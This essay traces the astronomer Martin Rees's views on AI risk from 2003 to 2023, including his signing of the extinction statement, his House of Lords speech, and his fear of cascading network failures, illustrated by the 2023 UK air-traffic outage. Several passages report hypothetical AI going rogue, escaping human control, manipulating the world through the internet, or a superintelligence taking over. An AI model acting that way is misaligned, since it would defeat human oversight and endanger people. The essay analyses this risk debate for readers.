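# Martin Rees in 2023 on AI's near-term harms and the risk of human extinction

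## What Rees said about AI before ChatGPT, 2003 to 2022

Martin Rees is a British cosmologist known for his research on black holes, quasars and the early universe. Since the early 2000s he has also written about how technology could cause disaster. He became Astronomer Royal, an honorary post, in 1995. He was also Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, from 2004 to 2012 and president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010 (Lambert, 2022, *This could be our last century on Earth*). He sits in the House of Lords, and in 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Because of this standing, politicians and scientists listen to his warnings as they do to those of few other writers on catastrophe, but he is not a specialist in AI or biology. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about his first book on technological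 disaster, he said that he wrote as a generally concerned scientist and quoted experts where he could.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and six months later Rees signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By then he had been writing about intelligent machines, on and off, for twenty years.

Rees's position is hard to follow without a few definitions. Near-term harms are harms from AI that exists now or soon will, such as lost jobs, disinformation, bias, fraud and misuse. Societal breakdown is the loss of a society's basic services and order, which people may survive and recover from. Extinction risk is the risk that every human dies. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In a takeover, an AI gains control over humanity against human wishes. Writers who fear a takeover usually mean one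 by a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) used a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the difference between breakdown and extinction matters. If one disaster killed 90 per cent of humanity and another killed everyone, the second would be only about a tenth worse by number of deaths. But if the people who would have lived later also count, it would be incomparably worse, because none of them would be born. Rees gave this as a reason for founding CSER. He feared that environmental damage, extreme climate change and technology with unintended consequences could set civilisation back catastrophically, but he wrote in the same essay that "they wouldn't wipe us all out".

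### The even odds of 2003

Rees's first book on these dangers, *Our Final Century* (2003), owes much of its fame to his estimate that the odds were "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would last to the end of the century, as quoted by Tickell (2003) in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. When Vision's interviewers asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, Rees said no. He meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. This is a little weaker than the sentence in the book, since a civilisation might rebuild after such a setback, but neither version is about human extinction.

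In a 2017 interview, Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, Rees was asked how he had calculated the figure and answered that "we can't really calculate it". He restated the figure as at least a 50 per cent risk of a very severe setback by 2100.

Some of the later confusion over whether Rees meant the end of civilisation or human extinction began with his book's title and subtitles. Rees called it *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher deleted the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Tickell's review gives the subtitle as "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". CSER's entry for the book, Rees (2004), *Our Final Century*, has two subtitles, one asking whether civilisation will survive the century and the other whether the human race will. Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, correctly reported that Rees had given civilisation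 an even chance. Raw Story then rewrote the interview and applied the odds to humanity, in a piece that Salon republished, *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving*. By January 2019 The Economist was reporting that Rees had put the risk of "human extinction by 2100" at around 50 per cent, in an introduction that CSER reproduced without correction as *Will humans wipe out humanity?* (2019).

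The figure also covers every cause that Rees considered, so it is not an estimate for AI alone. The reviewer in The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* listed genetically modified organisms, self-reproducing nanomachines, superintelligent robots, environmental disasters and astronomical hazards. In his essays and interviews from 2014 to 2022, Rees gave no separate estimate for superintelligent robots.

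### Jobs, networks and rogue machines, 2014 to 2018

Second-hand accounts of Rees's views on AI also went further than he did. In *What will robots do when they take us over?*, Smith (2014) recounted how the broadcaster Melvyn Bragg told an audience at the London School of Economics that Rees expected robots to replace humans within 50 to 60 years. Smith looked up what Rees had written and doubted that he believed it. The doubt was reasonable, because Rees had called the progress of machine intelligence up to then "patchy" in the University of Cambridge's *Will robots take over the world?*, a question-and-answer piece from 2013.

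Rees's November 2014 essay, which began as a lecture at Harvard, contains almost everything he would say about AI over the next eight years, but does not yet connect the ideas. He warned that electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time supply chains could fail rarely but catastrophically, as the financial system had in 2008. He did not mention AI in that passage, but discussed it later in the essay, under trends beyond 2050. He wrote that robots would replace white-collar workers as well as factory workers, and that even lawyers were under threat. Autonomous robots would probably transform society and its economy before 2100, he thought, although they might still be "idiot savants" without the full range of human abilities.

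Rees also raised the possibility of a machine escaping human control. He asked whether robots would stay docile or go "rogue", and whether a "hyper-computer" with a mind of its own might get into the internet and manipulate the rest of the world, with goals that had nothing to do with human wishes. He recalled the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s argument that a machine cleverer than people could design even cleverer machines, so it might be the last invention humans need ever make. Rees reported, without taking sides, that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind thought the field already needed guidelines, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such worries were misguided.

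AI was far from the centre of Rees's fears in the essay. His "worst nightmare" was a lone fanatic who releases an engineered virus in the belief that the planet holds too many people. When he turned to events that might end all life, he discussed whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, but did not mention AI. Still, he wrote that there were no grounds for confidence that humanity could survive the worst that future technologies might bring.

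Rees was consistently vague about timing. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees (2015) called scientists "rotten forecasters" and declined to predict the path of technology several decades ahead, pointing out that smartphones would have seemed magic twenty years earlier. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, a short essay for the website Edge, Rees (2015) maintained that experts disagreed about the speed of change but hardly at all about its direction. The cautious among "us", as he put it, thought in terms of centuries. The Edge essay also repeated the passage about the rogue computer and another warning from the 2014 essay, that a machine of oracular powers, even without rebelling, could give whoever controlled it dominance of international finance and strategy. He thought this differed only in degree from what quantitative hedge funds already did.

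By December Rees (2015) had widened the range, saying in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, a lecture printed in the magazine Prospect, that human-level AI might take decades or centuries. This time he credited the idea of a rogue machine to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* he found "scary and scholarly". He repeated his warning about networks almost word for word, but said more about jobs than before. He expected machines to take over routine legal work, medical diagnosis and some surgery, and thought plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest trades to automate. He asked whether robotics, like the car, would create as many jobs as it destroyed, and set out the case for redistributing the wealth it produced and creating public posts for carers and gardeners. The dangers he expected within 10 or 15 years were pandemics and small groups misusing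 biotechnology and computers.

In *On the Future* (2018), Rees also argued that if an algorithm sends people to prison, recommends surgery for them or lowers their credit rating, they should be able to learn the reasons and dispute them. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *On the Future by Rees*, on Overcoming Bias, that opaque algorithms already settled credit ratings and many medical choices, and that people lived with them. His reply shows that the practice was old, but it hardly answers the complaint that a prisoner or a patient deserves an explanation.

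In interviews around the book, Rees mostly mentioned AI as one item in a list. He told the magazine Undark that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", and that the threats from new technology lay in the misuse, by error or by design, of "bio, cyber, IT, and AI" (*On Humanity's Tenuous Future*). He feared setbacks that would cascade around an interconnected world. In the Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), he named only biotechnology and cyber-attack as his particular worries, arguing that whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere, and that no government can enforce a ban worldwide. He did not mention rogue machines in either interview.

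### Electronic successors

Alongside these fears, Rees held that there is no reason to think of humans as the end point of evolution, since the Sun has some six billion years left and deliberate design works much faster than Darwinian selection. In the Edge essay, he argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains but don't constrain silicon. Given enough time, he expected machines to do nearly all the thinking. In the Prospect lecture, he thought it likely that they would gain dominance on Earth, though he was not predicting a robot conquest.

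The version Rees gave the Carnegie Council begins with a few adventurers who settle on Mars by about 2100. Badly adapted to the planet and beyond the reach of regulators, they alter themselves with genetic modification and electronic implants, and perhaps eventually download their minds into machines. Such beings would not need an atmosphere, and if they were close to immortal, they would not be put off by a voyage of millions of years. When the interviewer asked whether the human race as we know it would survive the 21st century, Rees placed these changes after that century. Sulleyman (2017), in *Robots created by aliens will conquer space ahead of humans*, reported his estimate as "within a few centuries".

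So Rees was forecasting a succession rather than a takeover. People on Mars would choose to change themselves, and their descendants need not be hostile. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Black Holes, Alien Life, Dark Matter, and the Big Bang* (2022), he said that natural selection favours aggression as well as intelligence, whereas designers might select for intelligence alone. He thought the future would look bleak if the machines were zombies with no inner life, but he told Undark that if they were conscious, humans should "welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". A reviewer in the New Statesman found him strangely unmoved by the thought of his own species becoming obsolete.

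Hanson objected that most economic activity will stay on Earth until the Earth fills up, and that enhancements that help a settler on Mars will also give a competitive advantage on Earth. He thought Rees was offering a reassurance that nobody could back. The objection is good, because if competition drives the change on Earth, the people who are overtaken may have had no say in it. Rees's timetable was also looser than his answer to the Carnegie Council suggests. In 2022 he told Fridman that the transition from flesh and blood to partly electronic beings might happen this century, and he said much the same to Lambert. But he was describing the start of a long process, and he did not predict in either interview that machines will seize control by 2100.

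### Where AI stood by 2022

Rees told Fridman that "bio and cyber are the two biggest concerns", and he first discussed AI as a help to attackers. He cited a 2012 Pentagon report on a possible cyber-attack against the electricity grid of the eastern United States. Such an attack had then needed a state, but he thought a small group "empowered by AI" could perhaps now manage it. He also feared accidental network failures, which he had not connected with AI in 2014. If societies depended too much on AI and complex systems, he now said, those systems might break down, and even an innocent failure could be hard to mend. He asked listeners to imagine the pandemic without the internet.

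In the short term, his "big worry" about robots was their effect on the labour market and on people's self-respect. He wanted governments to tax the international companies that use them and spend the money on decently paid work in which being human is an asset, especially caring for old people. He also repeated his complaint about unexplained decisions when Fridman asked whether HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that puts its mission above the lives of the crew, was good or evil. The question invited him to talk about machines that turn on people, but Rees said that HAL was probably good in that context and went straight on to decisions about parole, surgery and bank credit.

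Rees gave no date for human-level AI. He cautioned that technologies tend to advance in a spurt and then level off, as passenger aircraft had after the jumbo jet. His other examples were spaceflight and mobile phones, none of them AI.

Rees sounded darker in September 2022, when he told Lambert that this might be the century "where we as humans destroy ourselves". The remark appears to contradict what he had told Undark four years earlier, but it looks more like loose talk than a new estimate. He went on to name two dangers, over-dependence on technology that could break down or be misused and the loud voice of extremists on social media, and neither is an obvious route to extinction. When Fridman suggested that a nuclear war would kill 99 per cent of humanity within five years, Rees answered that it might not be that bad, though it would devastate civilisation.

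Rees had also bet that bioterror or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400. Rees (2021) explained in *Wagering on catastrophe*, a joint article with Pinker, that the two had put off settling the bet because nobody could yet rule out a laboratory origin for Covid-19.

Before ChatGPT, Rees worried most about engineered pathogens and cyber-attacks, along with the slower dangers of climate change and population pressure. He ranked AI below these as a threat in its own right. His concerns about it were that it could strengthen an attacker, that essential services were coming to rely on it, and that people would lose their jobs to it. He had described machines going rogue three times in 2014 and 2015, but he did not raise that danger with Fridman or Lambert.

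## What Rees said in 2023 and the extinction statement he signed

By the spring of 2023 the threat from AI, which Rees had ranked below engineered pathogens and cyber-attacks, was on the front pages. The broadcaster John Humphrys, who writes a column for the polling company YouGov, had first written about ChatGPT because he feared that students would use it to write their essays. About two months later he quoted the Daily Mail's headline "AI could wipe out humanity" and called his earlier worry "monumentally trivial" by comparison. Two public appeals drove much of the coverage and, judging by the published names, Rees signed only the second.

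### The pause letter of March

The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Outsiders had to be able to verify the pause, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules for advanced AI. The letter raises near-term harms alongside fears of a takeover. It asks whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

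By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute printed a sample of the most prominent. Rees is not in the sample. He was so well known that the institute would probably have included him if he had signed, but a partial list can't prove that he didn't. The sample includes several of his colleagues, among them Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, who had founded CSER with him, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, listed as the centre's executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained on BBC radio why he had signed, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter's main demand was also hard to reconcile with Rees's 2018 remark that no government can enforce a ban on a technology worldwide.

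### One sentence on extinction

The second appeal, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. In one sentence of 22 words, its signatories say that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", which they place beside pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". They ask for much less than the first appeal did, and do not call on anyone to stop training AI systems.

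The Center deliberately kept the text short. It explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and it hoped a brief statement would overcome this obstacle and open up discussion. It also wanted experts and public figures who took these risks seriously to know how many others did. A longer text would have been worse for this purpose, because each added claim about causes, dates or remedies would have given somebody a reason not to sign.

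When Roose (2023) reported the statement for the New York Times in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people had signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rees is 74th in a copy of the list from October 2024. The Center for AI Safety listed him under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists", as a professor of physics at Cambridge, and did not mention CSER or the House of Lords. There is little doubt that the signature is his, because the Center confirmed each one by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

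The press release makes stronger claims than the sentence. Its headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had compared priorities, not the size of the risks. The release also specifies "advanced, future AI systems", a limit that the sentence lacks. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that governments and companies needed to address both immediate problems, such as malicious use and misinformation, and the possibility that future AIs might threaten human existence. Rees signed only the sentence, so neither the headline nor Hendrycks's remarks can be taken as his view.

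### The comment to the Daily Mail

When he signed the statement, Rees told the Daily Mail that he worried "less about some super-intelligent 'takeover'" than about over-reliance on "large-scale interconnected systems". He said hidden bugs could make such systems malfunction and the breakdowns might be hard to repair. He added that large failures of power grids or the internet could "cascade into catastrophic societal breakdown".

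Humphrys printed the comment twice in his YouGov column, crediting the Mail. The newspaper's print story of 31 May, *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'* by science editor Victoria Allen, leaves it out. It instead quotes another Cambridge signatory, the computer scientist David Krueger, who said that future AI systems might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Readers of the printed paper therefore saw the statement in its most alarming form. The story included some sceptics lower down, but no signatory whose main fear was something other than extinction.

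It is odd that Rees mentions neither AI nor extinction in the words Humphrys printed, since he had just signed a statement about both. A hidden bug in ordinary software can bring down a power grid, and Rees had given much the same warning about grids and supply chains in 2014 without mentioning AI. The societal breakdown he described to the Mail also falls short of extinction. However, he still treated a takeover as a worry, though a lesser one, and he did not tell the Mail how likely he thought either danger was.

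### What signing committed him to

Anyone who signs the sentence accepts that AI poses some risk of human extinction, that people can reduce that risk, and that governments everywhere should treat this as urgent. The sentence contains no probability, date, policy, or account of how extinction would happen.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, objected to this vagueness in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of comments for journalists. He argued that if anyone behind the statement could see a specific path to the deaths of eight billion people, they should describe it, and that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would certainly not lead there. Other contributors did suggest paths. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College in London, thought that fake evidence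 made with existing AI might tip a conflict into nuclear war. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a lecturer in robotics at the University of Surrey, read the statement as mostly a warning about misuse, such as using AI to help develop chemical weapons. Nothing in the statement is about weapons or misuse. He may have been thinking of the Center's other material, but his reading shows how easily people could take the statement as a warning about whichever danger already concerned them.

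Cristianini's objection is harder for Rees to answer than for a signatory who expects an AI takeover. A superintelligence with aims hostile to humanity could conceivably kill everyone. A grid failure across a continent might kill a great many people, but extinction would require something further, and Rees did not tell the Mail what that would be.

His signature and his comment can be reconciled through the view he had taken from Parfit in 2014, that even an unlikely extinction deserves a lot of attention. If the chance were one in a thousand, to pick a number purely for illustration, the expected loss among the eight billion people alive would be eight million lives, before counting future generations. Someone can accept this calculation and still think that a network failure is much more likely, and worry about it more. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, used similar reasoning in Parliament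 that July. He cited the economist Martin Weitzman's case for spending heavily on climate change because of its worst possible outcomes, and wanted governments to treat superintelligence the same way.

Rees did not give this explanation to the Mail, so it is only a plausible reading. The statement's wording supports it slightly, since it lists pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale risks", and Rees's answer to Fridman suggests he did not expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. A signatory could therefore group AI with the great disasters of a century without believing that any of them was likely to cause human extinction.

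Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, did not want to support the statement, though she seems to have agreed with Rees about which dangers were more likely. She told the Science Media Centre that AI "more stupid than smart" was much more likely to do serious harm to people and democracy than superhuman AI was to cause extinction, which is close to what Rees told the Mail. She feared that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from more pressing problems, such as the erosion of democracy, which she thought some company bosses preferred not to face. She and Rees differed over whether a public warning about extinction makes it easier or harder to deal with the other dangers, and Rees's signature suggests that he thought the warning worth giving.

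### Jobs, data and fake news in the Lords

Eight weeks after signing, Rees set out his views at greater length in a House of Lords debate on 24 July 2023, which Ravensdale opened and which was wholly about advanced AI. He spoke in the House again that November, directly before Holmes, in *King's Speech*, a debate on the government's programme that ranged as far as gambling and tourism.

Most of the July speech was about near-term harms, but Rees began with what computers do well. Their speed and memory let them manage large, fast-changing networks such as traffic and electricity grids better than people can, and he thought they could give China a planned economy of the kind Mao "could have only dreamed of". He then repeated his 2018 complaint about algorithms making decisions without explanation, this time adding that people would be entitled to feel uneasy even with compelling evidence that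 the machines made better decisions on average. This partly answers Hanson's reply that people already live with opaque algorithms, because Rees was defending a right to reasons, which a good average record doesn't remove.

Rees said much the same about jobs as he had in 2015. He listed threatened work ranging from manufacturing and retail distribution to accountancy and computer coding. He thought ChatGPT made legal work "especially vulnerable", because the legal literature is vast but self-contained and a machine can digest all of it. He had already predicted in 2015 that routine legal work would go, so ChatGPT seems to have strengthened that forecast.

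His remedy, also familiar, was to redistribute the wealth and spend it on more and better-paid carers. He called these jobs far more fulfilling than the ones in call centres or Amazon warehouses that AI could take over, and described the exchange as "win-win". Ten minutes earlier, Baroness Primarolo, a Labour peer, had said that software at Amazon's site in Coventry was holding workers on £10.50 an hour to targets they could never know, rather than replacing them. Rees's plan would help people who leave such jobs but do little for those who stay and are managed by an algorithm.

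Rees gave more weight to corporate power than he had in his 2022 interviews. He said "multinational quasi-monopolies" now managed the records of people's movements, health and spending. He acknowledged that the data had good uses, such as medical research, but said the companies' access to it was already shifting power away from governments. He also expected ChatGPT's successors to bring the faults of social media "writ large", with fake news, photographs and videos, and unmoderated extremist diatribes.

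Rees said even less about misuse, giving it a single word in the Lords, though with Fridman he had first discussed AI as a help to attackers. He might have said more, since Lord Anderson of Ipswich had just told the House how a generative model could find unknown nerve agents if it were set to search toxicity data for poisons instead of screening them out.

### "This may be scaremongering"

Rees turned to extinction about two-thirds of the way through his speech. He told the peers that "excited headlines" had quoted experts talking about human extinction, and that "this may be scaremongering". He did not mention that he had signed the one-sentence statement that prompted many of those headlines. He then called the misuse or malfunction of AI "certainly a potential societal threat on the scale of a pandemic".

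That is very close to the Statement on AI Risk, but without extinction or nuclear war. It still mentions a pandemic and a threat to society. The change does not necessarily mean that Rees regretted signing, since "may be" leaves the matter open and he could think the headlines exaggerated without thinking the risk was zero. Still, someone who heard only the speech would be unlikely to guess that he had called for reducing extinction risk to be a global priority.

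Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who had also signed the statement, spoke half an hour before Rees in the same debate and, unlike him, used most of his five minutes on extinction. He read the statement aloud, likened it to people shouting "Fire!" and warned that the time to escape might be running out. He also said that those who spoke of scaremongering were defending their commercial interests. That charge hardly fits Rees, who was sceptical of the headlines but wanted tighter rules on the companies.

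Rees then repeated the comparison he had made to the Mail, this time calling a takeover by superintelligence a "science-fiction scenario". He was more concerned that people would come to depend on interconnected networks whose failure could disrupt the electricity grid, GPS or the internet and cause breakdowns that "cascade globally". The speech connects AI with this danger more clearly than the newspaper comment does, because he had opened by praising AI's skill at running such networks, including electricity grids. People will rely on AI more as it gets better at this work. Later in the House of Lords debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones singled out the point and called overdependence on AI "a rather new but very clearly present risk". Rees had already made the connection in 2022 and had been worrying about the networks themselves for at least nine years.

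Rees gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, whether extinction, takeover or network failure, in either the comment or the speech. By contrast, Fairfax asked who would board an aeroplane if its engineers put the chance of a crash at 5 per cent, and Humphrys quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thought the likelihood of annihilation "close to zero but not impossible".

### Testing like drugs

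Rees said developers should test innovative algorithms thoroughly before wide deployment, as drug companies test a medicine before a government approves it. This is a milder demand than the pause letter's, because laboratories could train whatever they liked and would be restricted only at release. It addresses the risks that arise once a society relies on a system, but would do little about the risk that a superintelligence might escape from the laboratory. The drug analogy is also weaker for networks than for single products. A trial can show that a drug harms patients, but a cascading failure may arise from interactions between systems that each passed their own tests.

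He thought enforcement would be especially hard because a few multinational companies dominate the industry. He said they already move between countries to avoid fair taxation and could avoid AI rules in the same way. In 2018 he had doubted that worldwide bans would work because someone, somewhere, would always do what could be done. In 2023 he was concerned with large companies, which are easier to find than a lone individual. He asked how Britain could help set up an enforceable global system, and he welcomed the government's work on the problem but did not propose a design.

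At the end of the speech, Rees was less firm about his ranking of the dangers than he had been a minute or two before. He said it was still unclear whether autonomous robots would be "idiot savants", his phrase from 2014, or would display "wide-ranging superhuman intelligence". He said it was also unclear whether people who had become too dependent on them should worry more about "breakdowns and bugs" or about being outsmarted.

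## Why Rees feared network failure more than takeover, and what critics answered

Rees ended his July speech unsure whether people should worry more about breakdowns or about being outsmarted by AI, but he had developed the argument about breakdowns much more fully, in lectures and interviews since 2014. In his scenario, societies hand essential services such as electricity, air traffic control and food supply to linked systems that nobody fully understands. A hidden bug or an attack disables one system, which then overloads or disables others in a cascading failure. Repair is slow because the cause is hard to find, and public order breaks down within days.

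In a 2017 lecture for the University of Bath, Rees said that supermarket shelves would empty within days if supply chains failed. Late in 2023 he told The Times that a few days without the electricity grid would be a major disaster and might bring "a real social crisis", according to the Daily Express' *Disaster warning as expert warns attack would paralyse the UK 'within days'* (2023). The deputy prime minister had just urged households to stock up on torches, candles and battery radios. On the podcast Keen On America, after the 2024 Nobel prizes, Rees said society could collapse within "two or three days".

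The argument therefore depends on whether engineers could restore the grid before food and fuel ran out. If they could, the failure would be an expensive nuisance. Some repairs would certainly be slow. Ilan Kelman, a professor of disasters and health at University College London, told the Express that Britain would still be recovering if the 2012 solar storm that narrowly missed the Earth had hit, and asked readers to imagine replacing every transformer in the country. Rees offered less evidence about how people would behave. His usual precedent was the 2008 financial crisis, which caused enormous economic damage but did not end public order.

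### What AI adds

Most of Rees's argument does not depend on AI. A solar storm, for example, can happen without it, and the Express quotes nothing from him about AI. But AI could make several of the steps more likely.

People could become more dependent on AI, because fewer of them will keep the skill to run a grid without it. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) points out that a system can go wrong less often than people do and still cause larger accidents, if each error brings down a whole network rather than one component. He adds that companies may install AI that makes more mistakes than people because it is cheaper, especially if somebody else pays for the accidents.

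AI is also harder to inspect than ordinary software. Rees noted in the Bath lecture that the designers of machines that play Go and poker did not know how the machines reached their decisions. An engineer can usually trace a conventional bug to faulty or missing code, but the cause of a neural network's mistake may be spread over millions of numbers. AI also works fast, so a bad decision may take effect before an operator notices it.

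Finally, AI could help attackers. Monica Tigleanu of the insurance broker BMS told the Express that state-aligned groups probably could not yet destroy infrastructure, rather than just disrupt it, without outside help. AI might provide that help. Bales expects language models to let more people mount cyberattacks, and at greater scale, though he notes that AI may help defenders too. Attackers could do plenty of damage even before language models. The WannaCry attack, which he cites, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

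### The air traffic failure of August 2023

Five weeks after Rees spoke in the Lords, a computer failure in air traffic control, one of the networks on his list, disrupted flights across Britain. An independent panel later reconstructed the failure almost minute by minute in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

At 08:32 on 28 August, a bank holiday, a computer at the Swanwick control centre in Hampshire received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and had to extract the British part of the route. The plan did not name the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, which the rules allowed, so the software searched for the next point beyond it and found DVL, a code for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. In this plan it referred to Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared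 to leave British airspace before entering it. The software shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup computer took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down as well, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the computer handled about 800 in a busy hour. Controllers had four hours of plans stored, but the repair took five hours and 55 minutes. Each time engineers reconnected the computer, another system sent it the same plan and it failed again. The engineer needed for a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody brought in the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours had passed. Its engineers then found the answer in about 30 minutes.

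The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. Some travellers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend.

This was the kind of hidden bug Rees had described to the Mail. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without the problem occurring. NATS, the company that runs it, had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer's programmers left out the necessary logic. The 2018 version contained a different check that would have caught the faulty result, but NATS did not know about it, and it disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021. NATS also admitted that keeping an up-to-date map of its systems was "effectively impossible". It classed this as a minor finding, but the panel considered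 it a major one.

The failure also supports Rees on dependence. NATS estimated that doing even 80 per cent of the computer's work by hand would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, and that they would make more errors. The panel accepted that this was not worth doing. One failure cost as much as seven to nine years of those salaries, so relying on the computer was defensible but not free.

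The incident gave less support to the later steps of the argument. Disruption spread from the computer to airlines, airports and nearby hotels, but not to electricity, food or banking. NATS (2023) said in its preliminary report that its hundreds of other subsystems had worked normally throughout. British airspace stayed open, and 5,592 flights used it that day, about three-quarters of the number forecast. Neither NATS nor the panel found any safety incident that the failure had caused. The software had stopped when it could not process its data, and controllers had cut traffic to a level they could manage. This protected people in the air but stranded many passengers.

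There was no attacker, and no sign that AI played any part. The software followed explicit rules, so engineers could work out exactly what it had done, which might have been much harder with a neural network. The case is good evidence that complex systems contain faults nobody knows about, but it does little to show that such faults bring down societies.

### Bombs, viruses and data centres

Rees also feared biotechnology and cyberattacks because governments would struggle to police them. In the Bath lecture he said that building an atomic bomb requires large special-purpose facilities, whereas biotechnology uses small equipment that also has peaceful uses. Two years later he told Ian Tucker (2019) of the *Observer* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can monitor compliance with nuclear rules, but that governments have had little success enforcing drug or tax laws globally.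 He expected rules on cyber and biotechnology to be harder to enforce than nuclear rules too.

The most advanced AI does not fit this contrast well. Companies train it in large data centres that are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so in this respect it resembles a bomb more than a virus. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reported that OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *King’s Speech (4th Day)*, a peer quoted a proposal from scientists including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that governments should register training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

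Inspection would still be harder than for nuclear plants. The same data centre can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, so inspectors would have to examine the computing as well as the building. Once a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it on far less equipment than training it required. If a superintelligence requires an enormous training run, inspectors might notice the attempt, but they are much less likely to notice somebody using a finished model to plan a cyberattack or design a virus. This partly supports Rees's greater worry about misuse than takeover, but it also weakens his 2018 claim that no government can enforce a ban worldwide, at least for the largest systems.

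The air traffic failure suggests that being easy to inspect is not enough. NATS is a licensed company with its own regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, but the authority did not audit the software when NATS introduced it in 2018 or after the rewrite in 2021, because it expected little effect on safety. The authority's team overseeing NATS had two engineering inspectors after 2018, one fewer than before.

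### Price's low bar

That October, the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded CSER with Rees, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticising the journal *Nature* rather than Rees, whom he thanked for comments, but the principle applies to anyone who ranks a takeover below other dangers.

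Price borrowed an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments test many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Price argued that, similarly, people who want to set aside the risk of extinction carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want it investigated. He proposed the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. To show how badly confident managers can misjudge a danger, he recalled that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's management was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100.

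So a takeover is not safe to ignore just because Rees worries less about it. He did not claim that it was, and his use of Parfit in 2014 supports the same conclusion as Price's principle. The principle is less useful for deciding how much effort each danger deserves, which is the question Rees's ranking raises. The aviation figure is also less reliable than it looks. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so a crash rate can be calculated from experience, but there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a comparable rate.

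### Does talk of extinction distract?

Other critics thought the extinction statement had drawn attention to the wrong problem. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the Mail's Allen that the idea of AI surpassing and threatening humanity was "unrealistic and ultimately a deception from the real risks". According to Humphrys's YouGov column, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted society to concentrate on "very concrete harms" such as misinformation. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for the disaster scenarios, and that these scenarios had already distracted people from near-term harms.

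Rees agreed with much of this and spent most of his Lords speech on near-term harms. But his main fear only partly fits the critics' position, because a cascading failure that destroys a society is also hypothetical, whereas biased decisions and fraud are happening now.

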